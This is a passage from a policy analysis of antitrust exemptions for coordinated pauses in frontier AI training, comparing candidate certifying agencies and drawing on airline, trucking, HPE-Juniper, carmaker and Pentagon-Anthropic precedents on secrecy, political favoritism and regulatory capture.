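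Singh describes how Project Glasswing left some companies out of a security arrangement. Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to its Claude Mythos model so they could find and fix flaws in important software. CrowdStrike, a large security company, was included, but smaller security companies were not. Singh warns that security can serve as a pretext, and recalls that OpenAI first withheld GPT-2 as possibly too dangerous, but the feared harm did not follow. The public could check that prediction because OpenAI eventually released the model. If a classified certificate kept a model off the market permanently, the public could never check the reason.

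Section 708 gives outsiders one useful remedy, which is to ask the federal district court in Washington to order the release of transcripts and agreements that the government has improperly withheld. The judge considers the question afresh and can read the records in private, and the government has to justify keeping them secret. But the judge can decide only whether the records stay secret, not whether the halt was necessary.

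### What could be public

Congress could require a public certificate with a classified annex, so that subscribers and rivals could learn most of what they need without learning anything dangerous. The certificate would give the companies' names, the training they are allowed to stop, the start date, the latest end date, and the Attorney General's reasoning on competition. The annex would contain the test results and the intelligence.

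In the running example, the public part could say that the halt concerned biological weapons without naming the pathogen. A subscriber could see that the certificate covered training but not the release of a finished model. Anthropic and OpenAI published their cryptography findings in much the same way, describing the general problem and the remedy but not the method. If even the general problem were too dangerous to reveal, the certifier could delay the public part for a few weeks.

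Reviewers with security clearances could examine the annex. The court that approves secret intelligence surveillance heard almost entirely from the government until 2015, when Congress required it to appoint outside lawyers who could argue another view in important cases. A court reviewing a certificate could appoint a biologist and a competition economist with no ties to the AI companies. They might find that the test was unreliable or that a shorter halt would be enough. But they could not tell the fourth lab what they had read, so the lab would have to rely on them to make its case.

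Reports to Congress would do less for people who had lost money. Under section 708, the sponsor and the Attorney General must each report every year on the agreements in force. Congress can hold closed hearings, cut an agency's budget or change the law, but it cannot award damages, and its members may not even be able to warn the public. Senator Ron Wyden hinted for years that the government was interpreting a surveillance law in a way that would shock Americans, but he could not say that it was collecting their phone records until Edward Snowden leaked the proof in 2013.

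A deadline on secrecy would help plaintiffs more. Congress could require the certifier to publish the annex after two years unless a judge agreed that publication was still dangerous. It could also keep the four-year limit on antitrust damages suits from running until the annex was published. Companies would then know when they signed that they could still be sued for going beyond their certificate.

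## Can one agency judge both AI danger and harm to competition?

A certifier has to judge both AI danger and harm to competition correctly. These subjects have little to do with each other, and every existing candidate is weak in at least one. Supporters of a single certifier think it can hire or borrow the expertise it lacks. Opponents would split the decision so that biologists and antitrust lawyers each rule only on their own subject.

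The table below applies the certifier's five questions to the halt in the running example. "Now" means the agency already employs people who could start work on the question. "With new staff" means the agency does related work, or will once it exists, and could hire the other people it needs. "No" means the agency would have to rely on another agency's answer.

| | Justice Department | FTC | Commerce and CAISI | New AI regulator | National security body |
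|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the danger real? | No | No | Now | With new staff | With new staff |
| 2. Does the halt reduce it? | No | With new staff, for American labs only | With new staff | With new staff | With new staff |
| 3. Is it no broader than needed? | With new staff | With new staff | With new staff | With new staff | No |
| 4. What does it do to competition? | Now | Now | With new staff | With new staff | No |
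| 5. Are the companies keeping to it? | Now for price fixing, no for secret training | With new staff | With new staff | With new staff | With new staff |

Nobody can fully answer the second question today, because it depends on how soon a developer outside the agreement will have the same capability. For cyberattacks, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, Just Security reports. If the gap in biology were similar, open models would catch up during a nine-month halt but not during a three-month one.

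The third question needs both kinds of expert together. An economist might suggest letting the second company, which is two weeks from finishing its model, complete it but not release it. Whether that is safe depends on how well the company can guard a finished model against theft, which the economist cannot judge.

Even an agency that employed every specialist in the table would have to decide how much extra safety justifies a given loss to customers, and that decision is not a scientific or economic finding.

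### Approving a cartel or blocking a needed pause

A certifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can approve an agreement that is really a cartel, or that harms customers more than the danger warrants. It can also refuse or delay approval of a halt that would have prevented a disaster.

A rough calculation shows why agencies might weigh these errors differently. Suppose the halt costs subscribers $240 million, the loss in the earlier lawsuit example, and a biological attack would do $100 billion of damage. The halt is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 0.24 percentage points, or about one in 400. No evaluator can measure so small a change. Given that threshold, a safety official would approve almost any halt with a credible trigger. An antitrust official would answer that the same calculation justifies any agreement whose sponsors can describe a big enough disaster,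 and that the steel-pipe makers in *Allied Tube* also cited safety.

When the evidence is unclear, antitrust lawyers and CAISI's testers will each tend to treat a new case like the ones they know. Antitrust lawyers have seen many industries use safety as a pretext but have never seen an AI catastrophe. CAISI's testers regularly see models produce dangerous answers and have probably never investigated a cartel.

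The two agencies would also answer for different failures. If prices rise under a certificate, reporters will ask the antitrust agency why it approved the agreement. When an agreement is blocked, the public usually can't see what was lost. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on the market, possibly because they feared that work on unreleased ones would draw regulators' attention. Nobody knows whether joint tests of unreleased models would have found a problem.

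A disaster cannot be undone, and airline history suggests that a cartel's effects can also last long after its certificate ends.

### Two airlines in Hawaii

Airline agreements are the best evidence on this point because two federal agencies with different missions have reviewed them for decades. The Transportation Department decides whether to grant antitrust immunity to agreements on international flights, and the Justice Department sends it comments.

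After the September 11 attacks, Congress briefly let Transportation also immunize agreements on flights within a single state, if the state's governor declared the agreement necessary to keep air service available. Blair, Mak and Bonham (2007), in *Collusive Duopoly*, say that only Aloha and Hawaiian used this exemption. The two airlines, which carried more than 95 percent of passengers between Hawaii's main islands, wanted to jointly set their total number of seats and fly half each. An airline that carried more than its share of passengers would pay the other. Under one of the higher penalty rates, an extra passenger from Honolulu to Hilo would have cost the airline $64.80, when the cheapest ticket was $69.

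The two airlines' agreement is closer to a coordinated pause than anything else federal agencies have immunized in recent decades, because the rivals agreed to supply less and gave a public reason for it. In August 2002, the U.S. Department of Justice said in *Comments of the Department of Justice* that such an agreement would probably be illegal per se without immunity. The Department predicted higher fares and fewer flights, and warned that fares might stay high after the immunity ended. It also argued that neither airline was close to failing.

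The U.S. Department of Transportation approved the agreement a month later. Its *Order Approving Agreement and Granting Antitrust Immunity* (2002) said the department had no factual basis to find that the plan "would inevitably result in consumer harm". The department expected price-sensitive tourists and tour operators to hold fares down. As a precaution, it required monthly reports on fares and kept the power to revoke its approval at any time.

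Fares rose by 35 to 41 percent, according to *Antitrust Immunity and International Airline Alliances* (Gillespie and Richard, 2011), a paper by two Justice Department economists that cites a study by Rene Kamita. *Analyzing the Effects of Temporary Antitrust Immunity* (Kamita, 2010) found that fares stayed high until a new competitor arrived, two years after the immunity expired. The monthly reports did not prevent any of this, and the immunity ran until October 2003, the last month permitted.

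The Justice Department was right about fares but too confident about the airlines' finances. It had cited Hawaiian's $25 million purchase of its own shares in July 2002 as a sign of health, but Hawaiian filed for bankruptcy the following March. The Transportation Department's worry had some basis. However, Hawaiian kept flying throughout its bankruptcy, so the filing does not show that the islands would have lost service without the agreement.

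### Star Alliance in 2009

The agencies disagreed again when Continental Airlines asked to join United, Lufthansa and others in the part of the Star Alliance that had antitrust immunity. Four of the airlines also planned to share revenue on flights across the Atlantic. The Transportation Department tentatively approved the plan in April 2009, and the Justice Department objected in late June.

Much of the dispute was about what counts as a market. Transportation looked mainly at travel between whole regions and countries, where three large alliances would still compete. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Comments of the Department of Justice on the Show Cause Order* (2009) treated nonstop flights between two cities as a separate market, because many business travelers will not accept a connection. Justice Department economists used fares on existing routes to predict that nonstop passengers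 would pay 15 percent more where two competing airlines became one, and 6.6 percent more where three became two. Transportation expected more flights, shorter journeys and lower fares.

In July, the Transportation Department granted the immunity except on four transatlantic routes, four routes to Canada and all routes between the United States and Beijing, according to AviationPros' *DOT Approves Star Alliance Plan to Add Continental, Establish Joint Venture*. Antitrust law would still apply on those routes.

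Later studies partly support both agencies. Gillespie and Richard found that transatlantic nonstop fares were about 7 percent higher for each competitor lost. *Pricing by international airline alliances* (Brueckner and Singer, 2019), a study done for the Transportation Department, used data from 1997 to 2016. For the years after 2009, it found that immunity for two airlines on the same nonstop route raised economy fares by roughly 7 percent, about as much as removing a competitor. But passengers who had to change planes paid about 7 percent less when the airlines cooperated.

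Brueckner and Singer then estimated what would happen if the cooperation ended on two unnamed routes. In one quarter of 2015, nonstop passengers on the busier route would have saved about $2.1 million, and connecting passengers would have paid about $3.1 million more. On the other route, the figures were $0.5 million and $10.8 million. Passengers as a whole were better off with the cooperation, as the Department of Transportation had expected.

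That calculation removes the whole alliance, though, and airlines can stay allied without immunity. The Justice Department argued in 2009 that connecting passengers would get their savings with or without immunity, and Gillespie and Richard agreed. But Brueckner and Singer estimated that transatlantic alliances cut connecting economy fares by about 5 percent without immunity and about 10 percent with it. Even with two decades of ticket prices, economists disagree about whether the immunity was necessary.

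The two agencies compromised by excluding some routes, but the exclusions may not have protected anyone. Brueckner and Singer found no reliable evidence that such exclusions lower fares, although few routes had them.

In both cases the Justice Department was right about the direction of fares where rivals stopped competing. That is a good reason to let antitrust specialists make the finding on competition, but a weaker reason to give them the whole decision, because refusing Star immunity could have cost connecting passengers more than it saved other passengers. Transportation also refuses some requests. It later denied immunity to Hawaiian and Japan Airlines because they could get the benefits of cooperating without it, according to Competition Policy International's *US: Hawaiian Airlines turned down in antitrust request*.

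AI would be harder to judge than either case. Enough fare data is public for economists to check a forecast afterwards, but if a halt prevents an attack, there will be no data on the harm it avoided.

### Three ways to divide the decision

Congress could require separate findings from CAISI on the danger and from the Antitrust Division on the harm to customers. The agencies could work at the same time, so the decision would take only as long as the slower report. But the Division's report could not be a simple pass or fail, because a halt always reduces output and would therefore always fail. Someone would still have to compare the two reports. If the statute did not say who, each agency could later deny responsibility for the decision by saying it had judged only its own question.

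Dividing the findings between two agencies also fails if one must accept the other's finding without checking it. In Hawaii, the governor's declaration was supposed to establish the need for the agreement. The U.S. Department of Justice understood that the airlines had drafted the declaration for the governor to sign and had supported their claims to the state with a one-page letter from their chief executives. The Department of Transportation replied that the statute did not let it investigate the facts behind the declaration. An AI certifier could be in the same position if it had to accept a technical finding that rested on the companies' own tests.

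In the second arrangement, used for airlines, a single agency decides after hearing the other. This makes responsibility fairly clear and need not take long. The Transportation Department ruled on the Hawaiian agreement two months after the airlines applied. But Business Travel News (2009) reported that in the Star case, the Justice Department's late request to comment pushed the decision past a May 31 deadline. Even a month's delay would be too long for the halt in the running example.

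The weakness is that the deciding agency can ignore good advice. The Justice Department complained that Transportation's tentative Star order contained no analysis of competition on routes to Asia or Latin America. Outsiders may also be unable to tell how much the advice counted. Business Travel News' *U.S. Limits Immunity For Continental Star Carriers On Some EU Routes* said that Transportation had "heeded" the Justice Department, while Aviation Week's *US DOT 'not persuaded' by DOJ, grants ATI to CO/Star* described the same order as "largely overruling" it. That October, Senators Herb Kohl and Orrin Hatch announced that their antitrust subcommittee would examine whether Transportation should have the final say, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. A statute could require the deciding agency to answer each objection in writing.

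The law could instead require both agencies to agree, as it does for exporters' certificates and for voluntary agreements under section 708. This option would let the fewest cartels through but block the most needed pauses. Suppose each agency wrongly approves one cartel in five and wrongly refuses one needed pause in five, and that they err independently. Requiring both to approve would let through only 4 percent of cartels but block 36 percent of needed pauses. In practice their errors would overlap because both would rely on evidence from the same companies, so a second approval would stop fewer cartels than this suggests. Either agency could also block an application by doing nothing, and the public would be unsure which one was responsible.

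Wrongly delaying a halt can do harm faster than wrongly allowing one. On the earlier figures, a month's halt costs subscribers about $20 million, while a week's delay in approving it could let the second company finish its model. Congress could therefore let CAISI's technical finding alone support a certificate for 30 days. Any longer halt would also need the Antitrust Division's report and the signature of one named official who had read both the finding and the report. Given what happened in Hawaii, the short certificate should not renew automatically, because companies that learn to hold back together may keep doing so without permission.

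### Trial reviews

Congress could pay for a trial to find out which arrangement works. Reviewers would judge a dozen sample agreements before any company applies for a real certificate.

The organizers would plant faults in some of the samples. In one, the companies' sales staff would receive the training schedules. In another, the evaluator could raise the standard for resuming whenever a single company asked. A third would rely on a test whose answers had leaked into the model's training data. The rest would be sound, and a few might copy real cases, such as the 2025 exchange of models between OpenAI and Anthropic. Three teams, one from the Antitrust Division, one from CAISI and one drawn from both, would each review all twelve samples within five working days.

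The organizers would then count the faults each team found, the sound agreements it refused and the days it took. If CAISI's team, with two or three borrowed economists, caught the sales-staff problem as often as the joint team did, the case for a second agency would be much weaker. If antitrust lawyers caught the leaked test once they had a CAISI report, the Division could decide alone with CAISI's advice. If each team missed most of the faults outside its own field even with help, Congress should divide the decision between the two agencies and accept the delay.

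Planted faults cannot test whether anyone can answer the second question, about what a halt achieves. To test that, the teams could forecast when an open-weight model will match a capability that only closed models have today, and the organizers could compare the forecasts with what happens over the next year. A team whose forecasts are regularly wrong by six months should not certify a three-month halt based on its own forecast.

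## Would clearance be traded for political favor?

If an agency grants exemptions case by case, the official who signs them can trade them for political favor. A trial with sample agreements can show whether reviewers understand the evidence, but not how an official will decide when the President wants a particular answer.

An official might certify a weak agreement because the companies had hired the President's friends or promised something he wanted. The same official might refuse a sound agreement, or investigate the companies that made it, because they had opposed the President. Other businesses would lobby too. A chip maker might ask the White House to prevent a halt. Companies could seek a favorable decision without a bribe by offering a campaign donation, a new factory or easier terms for military use of a model.

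### Settlements with well-connected companies

In 1971 the Nixon administration settled an antitrust case against the conglomerate ITT, which kept the Hartford Fire Insurance Company and agreed to sell several smaller businesses. At Senate hearings the next year, critics alleged that ITT had offered to help pay for the 1972 Republican convention in return for the settlement. The Justice Department also had ordinary reasons to settle, including the risk of losing in court, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026).

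White House tapes later proved that Nixon had interfered. In April 1971 he ordered Richard Kleindienst, the deputy attorney general, to drop an appeal in another ITT merger case but withdrew the order within days. Kleindienst had told the senators that nobody at the White House interfered, and in 1974 he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor over his testimony. Prosecutors never charged anyone with selling the settlement.

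Congress responded in 1974 with the Tunney Act, which requires a federal judge to decide whether an antitrust settlement is in the public interest. The Department has to explain which alternatives it considered and answer public comments. The company has to list its contacts with the government.

The case of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) was a hard test of the Act. HPE agreed in January 2024 to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second- and third-largest American sellers of wireless networks for large organizations. In January 2025 the Department sued to stop the purchase, and that same month HPE hired three advisers with ties to the new administration. William Levi had recommended candidates for senior Justice Department jobs. Mike Davis was a friend of Gail Slater, who was about to lead the Antitrust Division. In his first public comment on the lawsuit,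 Davis had supported it: "3 into 2? You must sue." Arthur Schwartz was reportedly close to the Vice President.

HPE offered to license some of Juniper's software to a competitor. It also offered an "Invest in America" plan, with more than $70 billion of investment over five years, a bigger factory in Wisconsin and commitments on visas and American jobs. Roger Alford, Slater's principal deputy, testified that she objected "vehemently" to putting such a plan in a merger settlement. He also testified that Slater told him Davis had threatened to destroy her job if she did not approve the deal.

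The Division wanted HPE to sell a large part of Juniper's business and rejected HPE's offers. HPE then bypassed the Division and went to Chad Mizelle, the Department's chief of staff, and Stanley Woodward, the acting Associate Attorney General. HPE and the Department settled in late June 2025, less than two weeks before trial. HPE agreed to license the software and sell a product line that had 0.1 percent of the market. The investment plan and a promise not to raise prices for a year were cut from the text in the final hours.

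In July the Department fired Alford and another senior Division official, Bill Rinner, for what it called "insubordination". In an August speech, *The Rule of Law Versus the Rule of Lobbyists*, Alford (2025) said that Mizelle and Woodward had "perverted justice" and that cases now depended on "political connections, not the legal merits". He also said he had no reason to think the White House was involved.

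Slater left on February 12, 2026. Bloomberg ran the headline *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster*. Sources in the ABA Journal's *Justice Department's head of antitrust resigns amid tensions on enforcement* described a conflict with Department leaders over how aggressively to enforce the law. Attorney General Pam Bondi publicly thanked her for her service.

HPE says it appealed to senior officials because the Division had sent mixed signals and ignored the merger's benefits for national security. The complaint about mixed signals has some merit. After a meeting at a Washington club on April 30, 2025, HPE's chief legal officer believed that Omeed Assefi, one of Slater's deputies, had agreed to settle. Assefi later became the Division's acting head, the official who would receive notices of AI halts under the Schiff-Banks bill. The government's case was also weakened by the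 merged company's expected market share of about 27 percent, below the 30 percent at which mergers are presumed illegal under a Supreme Court precedent, though the merger did fail the agencies' own test for concentration.

The attorneys general of 12 states and the District of Columbia intervened and questioned the participants under oath. US District Judge P. Casey Pitts found two violations of the Tunney Act. First, HPE had not disclosed its representatives' talks with officials at the CIA, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, or Schwartz's talks with Mizelle and Woodward. Second, the Justice Department had told the public that a trial was the only alternative it considered, when it had considered three others.

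Pitts still approved the settlement on August 12, 2026. He could not reject it solely because of how the parties had reached it, and if he had rejected it, the government could have dropped the case and left customers with no remedy. An HPE spokesman told *Daily Journal* reporter Anderson that any disclosure problems were "procedural and non-prejudicial". California Attorney General Bonta complained in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval* that the court approved the deal "under duress". Some legal experts wondered whether the Tunney Act still had any practical effect, according to the *Daily Journal*'s *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026).

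The court record shows that Department leaders overrode the Division after a lobbying campaign. It does not show that anyone gave anything in exchange for that decision, and HPE denies any side deal on investment.

### The carmakers who sided with California

A 2019 investigation of four carmakers is the closest precedent for an AI pause that the President opposes. That July, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen accepted California emissions limits stricter than those the Trump administration was preparing. On August 21, the President attacked the arrangement on Twitter. The next day, the Antitrust Division opened an investigation into whether the companies had conspired.

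John Elias, a career prosecutor at the Division who became a whistleblower, told a House committee that the Division's political leaders had ordered staff to open the case that same day (Elias, 2020, *Testimony of John W. Elias*). He said the lawyers who received it doubted its legal and factual basis.

The Department of Justice (2020) wrote in reply to Senator Sheldon Whitehouse that it had needed to know whether the carmakers had agreed with each other or only with California. Their announcement contained the words "we all agree". The Department also argued that ignoring possible collusion because its goals were popular would itself be political. Each company then swore that it had dealt with California separately, and the Division closed the case in January 2020. Bloomberg's *U.S. closes antitrust probe of automakers over emissions deal* (2020) reported the closure on February 7.

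The Department's inspector general later reviewed thousands of documents and found too little evidence of improper political influence to justify a fuller inquiry. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Preliminary Review of Allegations Concerning the Antitrust Division's Handling of the Automakers* (2024), officials first discussed the arrangement on July 30, three weeks before the tweets. According to notes from that meeting, the carmakers "would voluntarily restrict output". A plaintiff would describe an AI halt the same way. By August 6, career lawyers had drafted a memo concluding that the arrangement might be illegal.

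The lawyer who supervised the memo had less than two hours on August 22 to turn it into the document that opened the case. He stood by its legal analysis, but the hurry later made him suspicious. The inspector general wrote that the timing "gave us pause" and never got a complete explanation for it.

A senior official in the Department's environment division had also told the antitrust office in an August 15 email that supporters of the arrangement wanted to "stick a finger in the eye of the President". He asked whether the Division could send subpoenas soon. An antitrust official told the inspector general that he had protested the same day. The sender declined an interview, and the inspector general cannot compel former employees to testify.

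An investigation can hurt a company even if it finds nothing. According to Elias, Attorney General William Barr ordered a full review of a merger between two marijuana companies, MedMen and PharmaCann, in March 2019 because he disliked their business. The Division's staff had already advised that the merger was unlikely to harm competition. The companies handed over 1.3 million documents, MedMen's share price fell by about a third, and the merger collapsed. MedMen blamed regulatory delay. Similar reviews followed, and marijuana mergers accounted for 9 of the 31 deals the Division examined most closely that fiscal year. Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2020) reports that a spokeswoman denied the Division had acted inappropriately in any investigation.

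### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest AI case began as a contract dispute. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

On February 27 and March 3, 2026, the President and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. No American company had ever received that label, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

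Anthropic said the government was punishing it for disagreeing with the administration. In May its lawyer argued that a customer who dislikes a product can simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The administration thought the dispute was about who commands the armed forces. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the President and the Department, "not a tech company", according to CGTN (2026).

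The company sued in two courts because, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief, the Pentagon had issued separate designations under two statutes. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked one designation while the case continued, but on April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. According to MeriTalk, the appeals court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military purchasing during a conflict.

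In late August, Lin ruled for Anthropic again, writing of the government's justification, "The record is slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the government was likely to appeal and that the Washington case was still pending.

Between the spring rulings and that decision, the Commerce Department also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks. An administration in a dispute like this could use an antitrust certificate as leverage. If Anthropic were the second company in the running example, officials could withhold the certificate until it accepted the military's terms, and the other two companies would have a reason to pressure it to agree.

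### Which candidates are most exposed

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, moving the decision from one existing agency to another offers little protection. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* says the FTC is now "as beholden to the White House" as the Justice Department. The candidate agencies still differ in what else they can use as leverage, how many people a lobbyist must win over, and how much outsiders can see.

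| | Who would decide | Other leverage over AI companies | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | One official, whom the Attorney General can overrule | Merger challenges, criminal charges | A published letter and most supporting documents |
| FTC | A majority of the commissioners | Merger challenges, consumer protection cases | Votes and any dissents |
| Commerce and CAISI | The Secretary | Export controls | A public notice, if Congress copied the exporters' procedure |
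| New AI regulator | Probably an official under the Commerce Secretary | Power to block a model's release | Whatever its statute required |
| National security body | A Cabinet member, an agency director or a committee | Military contracts, supply chain labels | Perhaps nothing for years |

A certifier with a lot of other leverage over companies can easily trade clearance for favors without writing anything down. A company might accept new contract terms in March and receive its certificate in April, and nobody could prove a connection. This risk is greatest with a national security body, with Commerce close behind. An AI regulator that only certified agreements would have the least to bargain with, but the bills before Congress would also give it power over releases.

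Requiring two agencies to sign does not solve the problem, because both agency heads serve the same president. More people would learn of a favor and might object, but lobbyists would also have more agencies to lobby. HPE's representatives met CIA and Defense Department officials while the Antitrust Division was turning down their offers, and intelligence officials, including the CIA director, reportedly came to support the company.

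### How well the safeguards would work

Written criteria can keep unrelated promises out of the decision. Pitts found that HPE's investment plan had no connection to the market in the case. Congress could forbid a certifier from accepting such an offer. Criteria are less useful against an official who wants to refuse, because the evidence of danger will nearly always be uncertain enough to justify a refusal. They also do little to prevent investigations. The Division's manual requires "reason to believe" that someone may have broken the law, and press reports and public documents about the carmakers met that standard.

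A deadline prevents officials from holding an application until the companies offer something, but it cannot prevent them from granting a favor quickly. HPE sent the Department a draft settlement at 4:54 one morning, and the parties filed the final version less than 24 hours later.

Published reasons are only as reliable as the people who write them. HPE drafted the public explanation of its own settlement, and Rinner testified that the Department changed nothing significant except to remove the promise on prices. Congress could require the certifier to publish its staff's recommendation with its decision. Some staff might then write more cautiously, but publication would also protect honest officials. For example, the memo that career lawyers finished two weeks before the President's tweets was some of the best evidence in favor of the Division's leaders.

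Contact logs have a similar weakness, because companies can leave contacts out. The Tunney Act sets no clear penalty for that, and HPE suffered none. The Department's limits on White House contacts come from its own policies. The Division's head, Makan Delrahim, relied on a 2009 memo from a former attorney general in written answers that Whitehouse (2020) sent to the inspector general, and a later attorney general can replace such a memo.

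For AI certificates, Congress could require companies and officials to log every contact about an application, including contacts with other agencies and the White House. A company that knowingly omitted a contact would lose its protection. But a log would not have helped in the carmakers' case, because the President had stated his opinion in public.

Court review should work better for certificates than it did for HPE. Pitts had to consider that the government might drop the merger case if he rejected the settlement. A judge who canceled a certificate would not face that risk, because ordinary antitrust law would apply again and subscribers could sue. Congress could also let state attorneys general take part and question witnesses, since their work revealed most of what is known about how the HPE settlement came about. But ten months passed between the states' request to intervene and the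 ruling, so a six-month certificate would have expired before the court ruled.

Courts can do less about a wrongful refusal. Lin blocked the first Pentagon designation 17 days after Anthropic sued. That is fast for a federal court, but the second company in the running example would have finished its model by then. The conflicting rulings in San Francisco and Washington also suggest that the result may depend on where a company can sue, especially when the government cites national security.

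Automatic protection on notice, as in the Schiff-Banks bill, gives officials the least to trade because companies don't need their permission. It also screens agreements the least, and an attorney general who liked the companies could leave even a cartel alone. One who disliked them could still open an investigation, as with the carmakers.

Congress could combine the two systems by automatically protecting any properly notified halt for 30 days and requiring a certificate after that. Officials could then trade only the extension for political favor, though even the worst cartel could get a month of protection by filing notice. A short-term certificate based on CAISI's finding alone would screen out more weak agreements than automatic protection would, but CAISI also answers to the President.

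### Accountability to voters

Supporters of presidential control would say that much of this treats democratic control as corruption. They would repeat the argument from *Slaughter* that the President answers to voters. An official whom nobody can remove may also have favorites, and voters can do nothing about it.

The argument is strong for general policy. If a president announces that the certifier will refuse every coordinated pause because the country must not slow down, every company gets the same answer, and voters and Congress can judge it. The argument is much weaker when the answer depends on who applies. Few voters will choose a president because of one antitrust certificate, and the public can hold him responsible only for what it knows. Pitts wrote that without the states, the public would never have learned that Department leaders overrode the Division's staff.

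To separate policy from favoritism, airline law lets the President disapprove certain Transportation Department decisions on international routes for reasons of foreign relations or national defense, but not for economic reasons or to choose between airlines. Congress could put a similar limit in an AI exemption and require the President to publish any order to grant or refuse a certificate. After *Slaughter*, though, a president legally barred from overruling the certifier could still dismiss the official who signs the certificates.

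## Would the certifier come to serve the AI companies?

A certifier that refused every request from the White House could still be captured, meaning that it could drift toward serving the companies it oversees. Political favor depends on an official who wants something from a company, or who takes orders from someone who does. Industry influence can capture an agency even when its officials want nothing from the companies and believe they are protecting the public.

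The worry that regulators will come to serve the companies they regulate is old. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). He predicted that as the commission aged, it would come to "take the business and railroad view of things".

### What counts as capture

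Stigler (1971) argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His explanation was that a company may have millions of dollars at stake in a regulator's decision and will pay to influence it, while each customer loses too little to follow the matter. Stigler thought companies would rather have rules that keep out rivals than subsidies, which they would have to share with every newcomer.

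Stigler's evidence was thin. He found stricter limits on truck weights in states where railroad trips were short and trucks competed most with trains, and he attributed them to the railroads' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, offer another explanation: states with short railroad trips may be more crowded, which would make heavy trucks more dangerous there. Stigler's former student Sam Peltzman later called Stigler's 1971 account of the captured regulator "overstated but highly provocative", according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

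Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for much more proof of capture. Anyone who alleges it must first say what the public interest requires, specifically enough for others to dispute. They must then show that policy shifted away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry deliberately did something that could plausibly have caused much of the shift.

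Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, regulation does less good than it should but is still better than nothing, while under strong capture the public would be better off if Congress abolished the regulation or replaced the agency. They add corrosive capture, a type Stigler did not have in mind, in which companies persuade an agency to weaken its rules or enforce them feebly.

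An AI certifier could fail by approving a halt whose main effect is to protect the leading labs from a challenger, or by no longer checking whether the labs had halted. But a halt that happens to help the market leader would not prove that the companies had captured the certifier. The economist Roger Noll warned that all regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them.

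### Sixty years of joint trucking rates

In the 1940s, American railroads and trucking companies set many of their prices together through associations called rate bureaus. The Justice Department and several states challenged them under antitrust law, and the carriers turned to Congress. *Public Law 662* (U.S. Congress, 1948), better known as the Reed-Bulwinkle Act, required the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to approve a bureau's agreement if an exemption would further "the national transportation policy". Approval protected the members from antitrust suits.

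President Truman had vetoed the bill. In his message (Truman Library 1948), he called the standard vague and objected that the ICC would approve only a bureau's procedures, while the exemption would cover all the prices its members later agreed on. Congress overrode the veto within five days.

Truman's second objection applies to the running example. If a certifier approves the agreement before any model fails a test, it approves a procedure, and the companies could later halt several times without another review. Congress could limit that risk by requiring a new finding for any halt longer than 30 days.

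The 1948 act had safeguards. Interested parties could ask for a hearing, the ICC could inspect a bureau's records and withdraw its approval, and every member kept the "free and unrestrained right" to set its own price. But almost all trucking companies joined a bureau and few departed from its rates, according to the FTC's *Trucking Deregulation in the United States* (2007). A right to leave an AI agreement at any time might also do little to protect competition.

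Daniel and Kleit (1994), in *Disentangling Regulatory Policy*, tried to measure how the exemption affected trucking rates. States had their own trucking rules, and only about half gave the bureaus antitrust immunity. Using 1987 rates from 39 states, Daniel and Kleit matched each route inside a state with one of similar length that started in the same city and crossed a state line. For shipments under 10,000 pounds, immunity raised rates by more than 12 percent and strict limits on new companies raised them by more than 20 percent. For larger loads, neither had a significant effect.

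Their percentages are approximate because they come from published rates adjusted for typical discounts, but the difference between small and large shipments is still informative. Anyone with a truck can carry a full load, but small shipments require a network of terminals, which makes it harder for a new company to undercut a joint price. Frontier AI is more like the small-shipment business. The bureaus' supporters had argued that immunity would help carriers exchange information and cut costs, much as AI companies now argue that it would help them improve safety. The two economists concluded that immunity "facilitates rate increases, not cost reductions", and the FTC quoted them.

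Congress opened trucking to competition in 1980 and removed much of the bureaus' immunity. Rates for full loads fell by about 25 percent between 1977 and 1982, and rates for small shipments fell by about 12 percent, although fuel prices more than doubled. The number of general freight carriers rose from 18,045 in 1980 to 30,481 at the end of 1984, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Time to Complete Trucking Deregulation*. These figures reflect all the reforms together.

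It is less clear that the trucking companies had captured the ICC. Congress wrote the vague standard, so much of the blame belongs to the statute. The ICC was also loosening its own rules before the 1980 law passed, which a permanently captured agency would not have done. According to Econlib, Congress acted partly to limit those changes.

### Airlines that cut flights together

From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. It never gave a new domestic airline the certificate required for major interstate routes, although 79 applied after 1950, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*.

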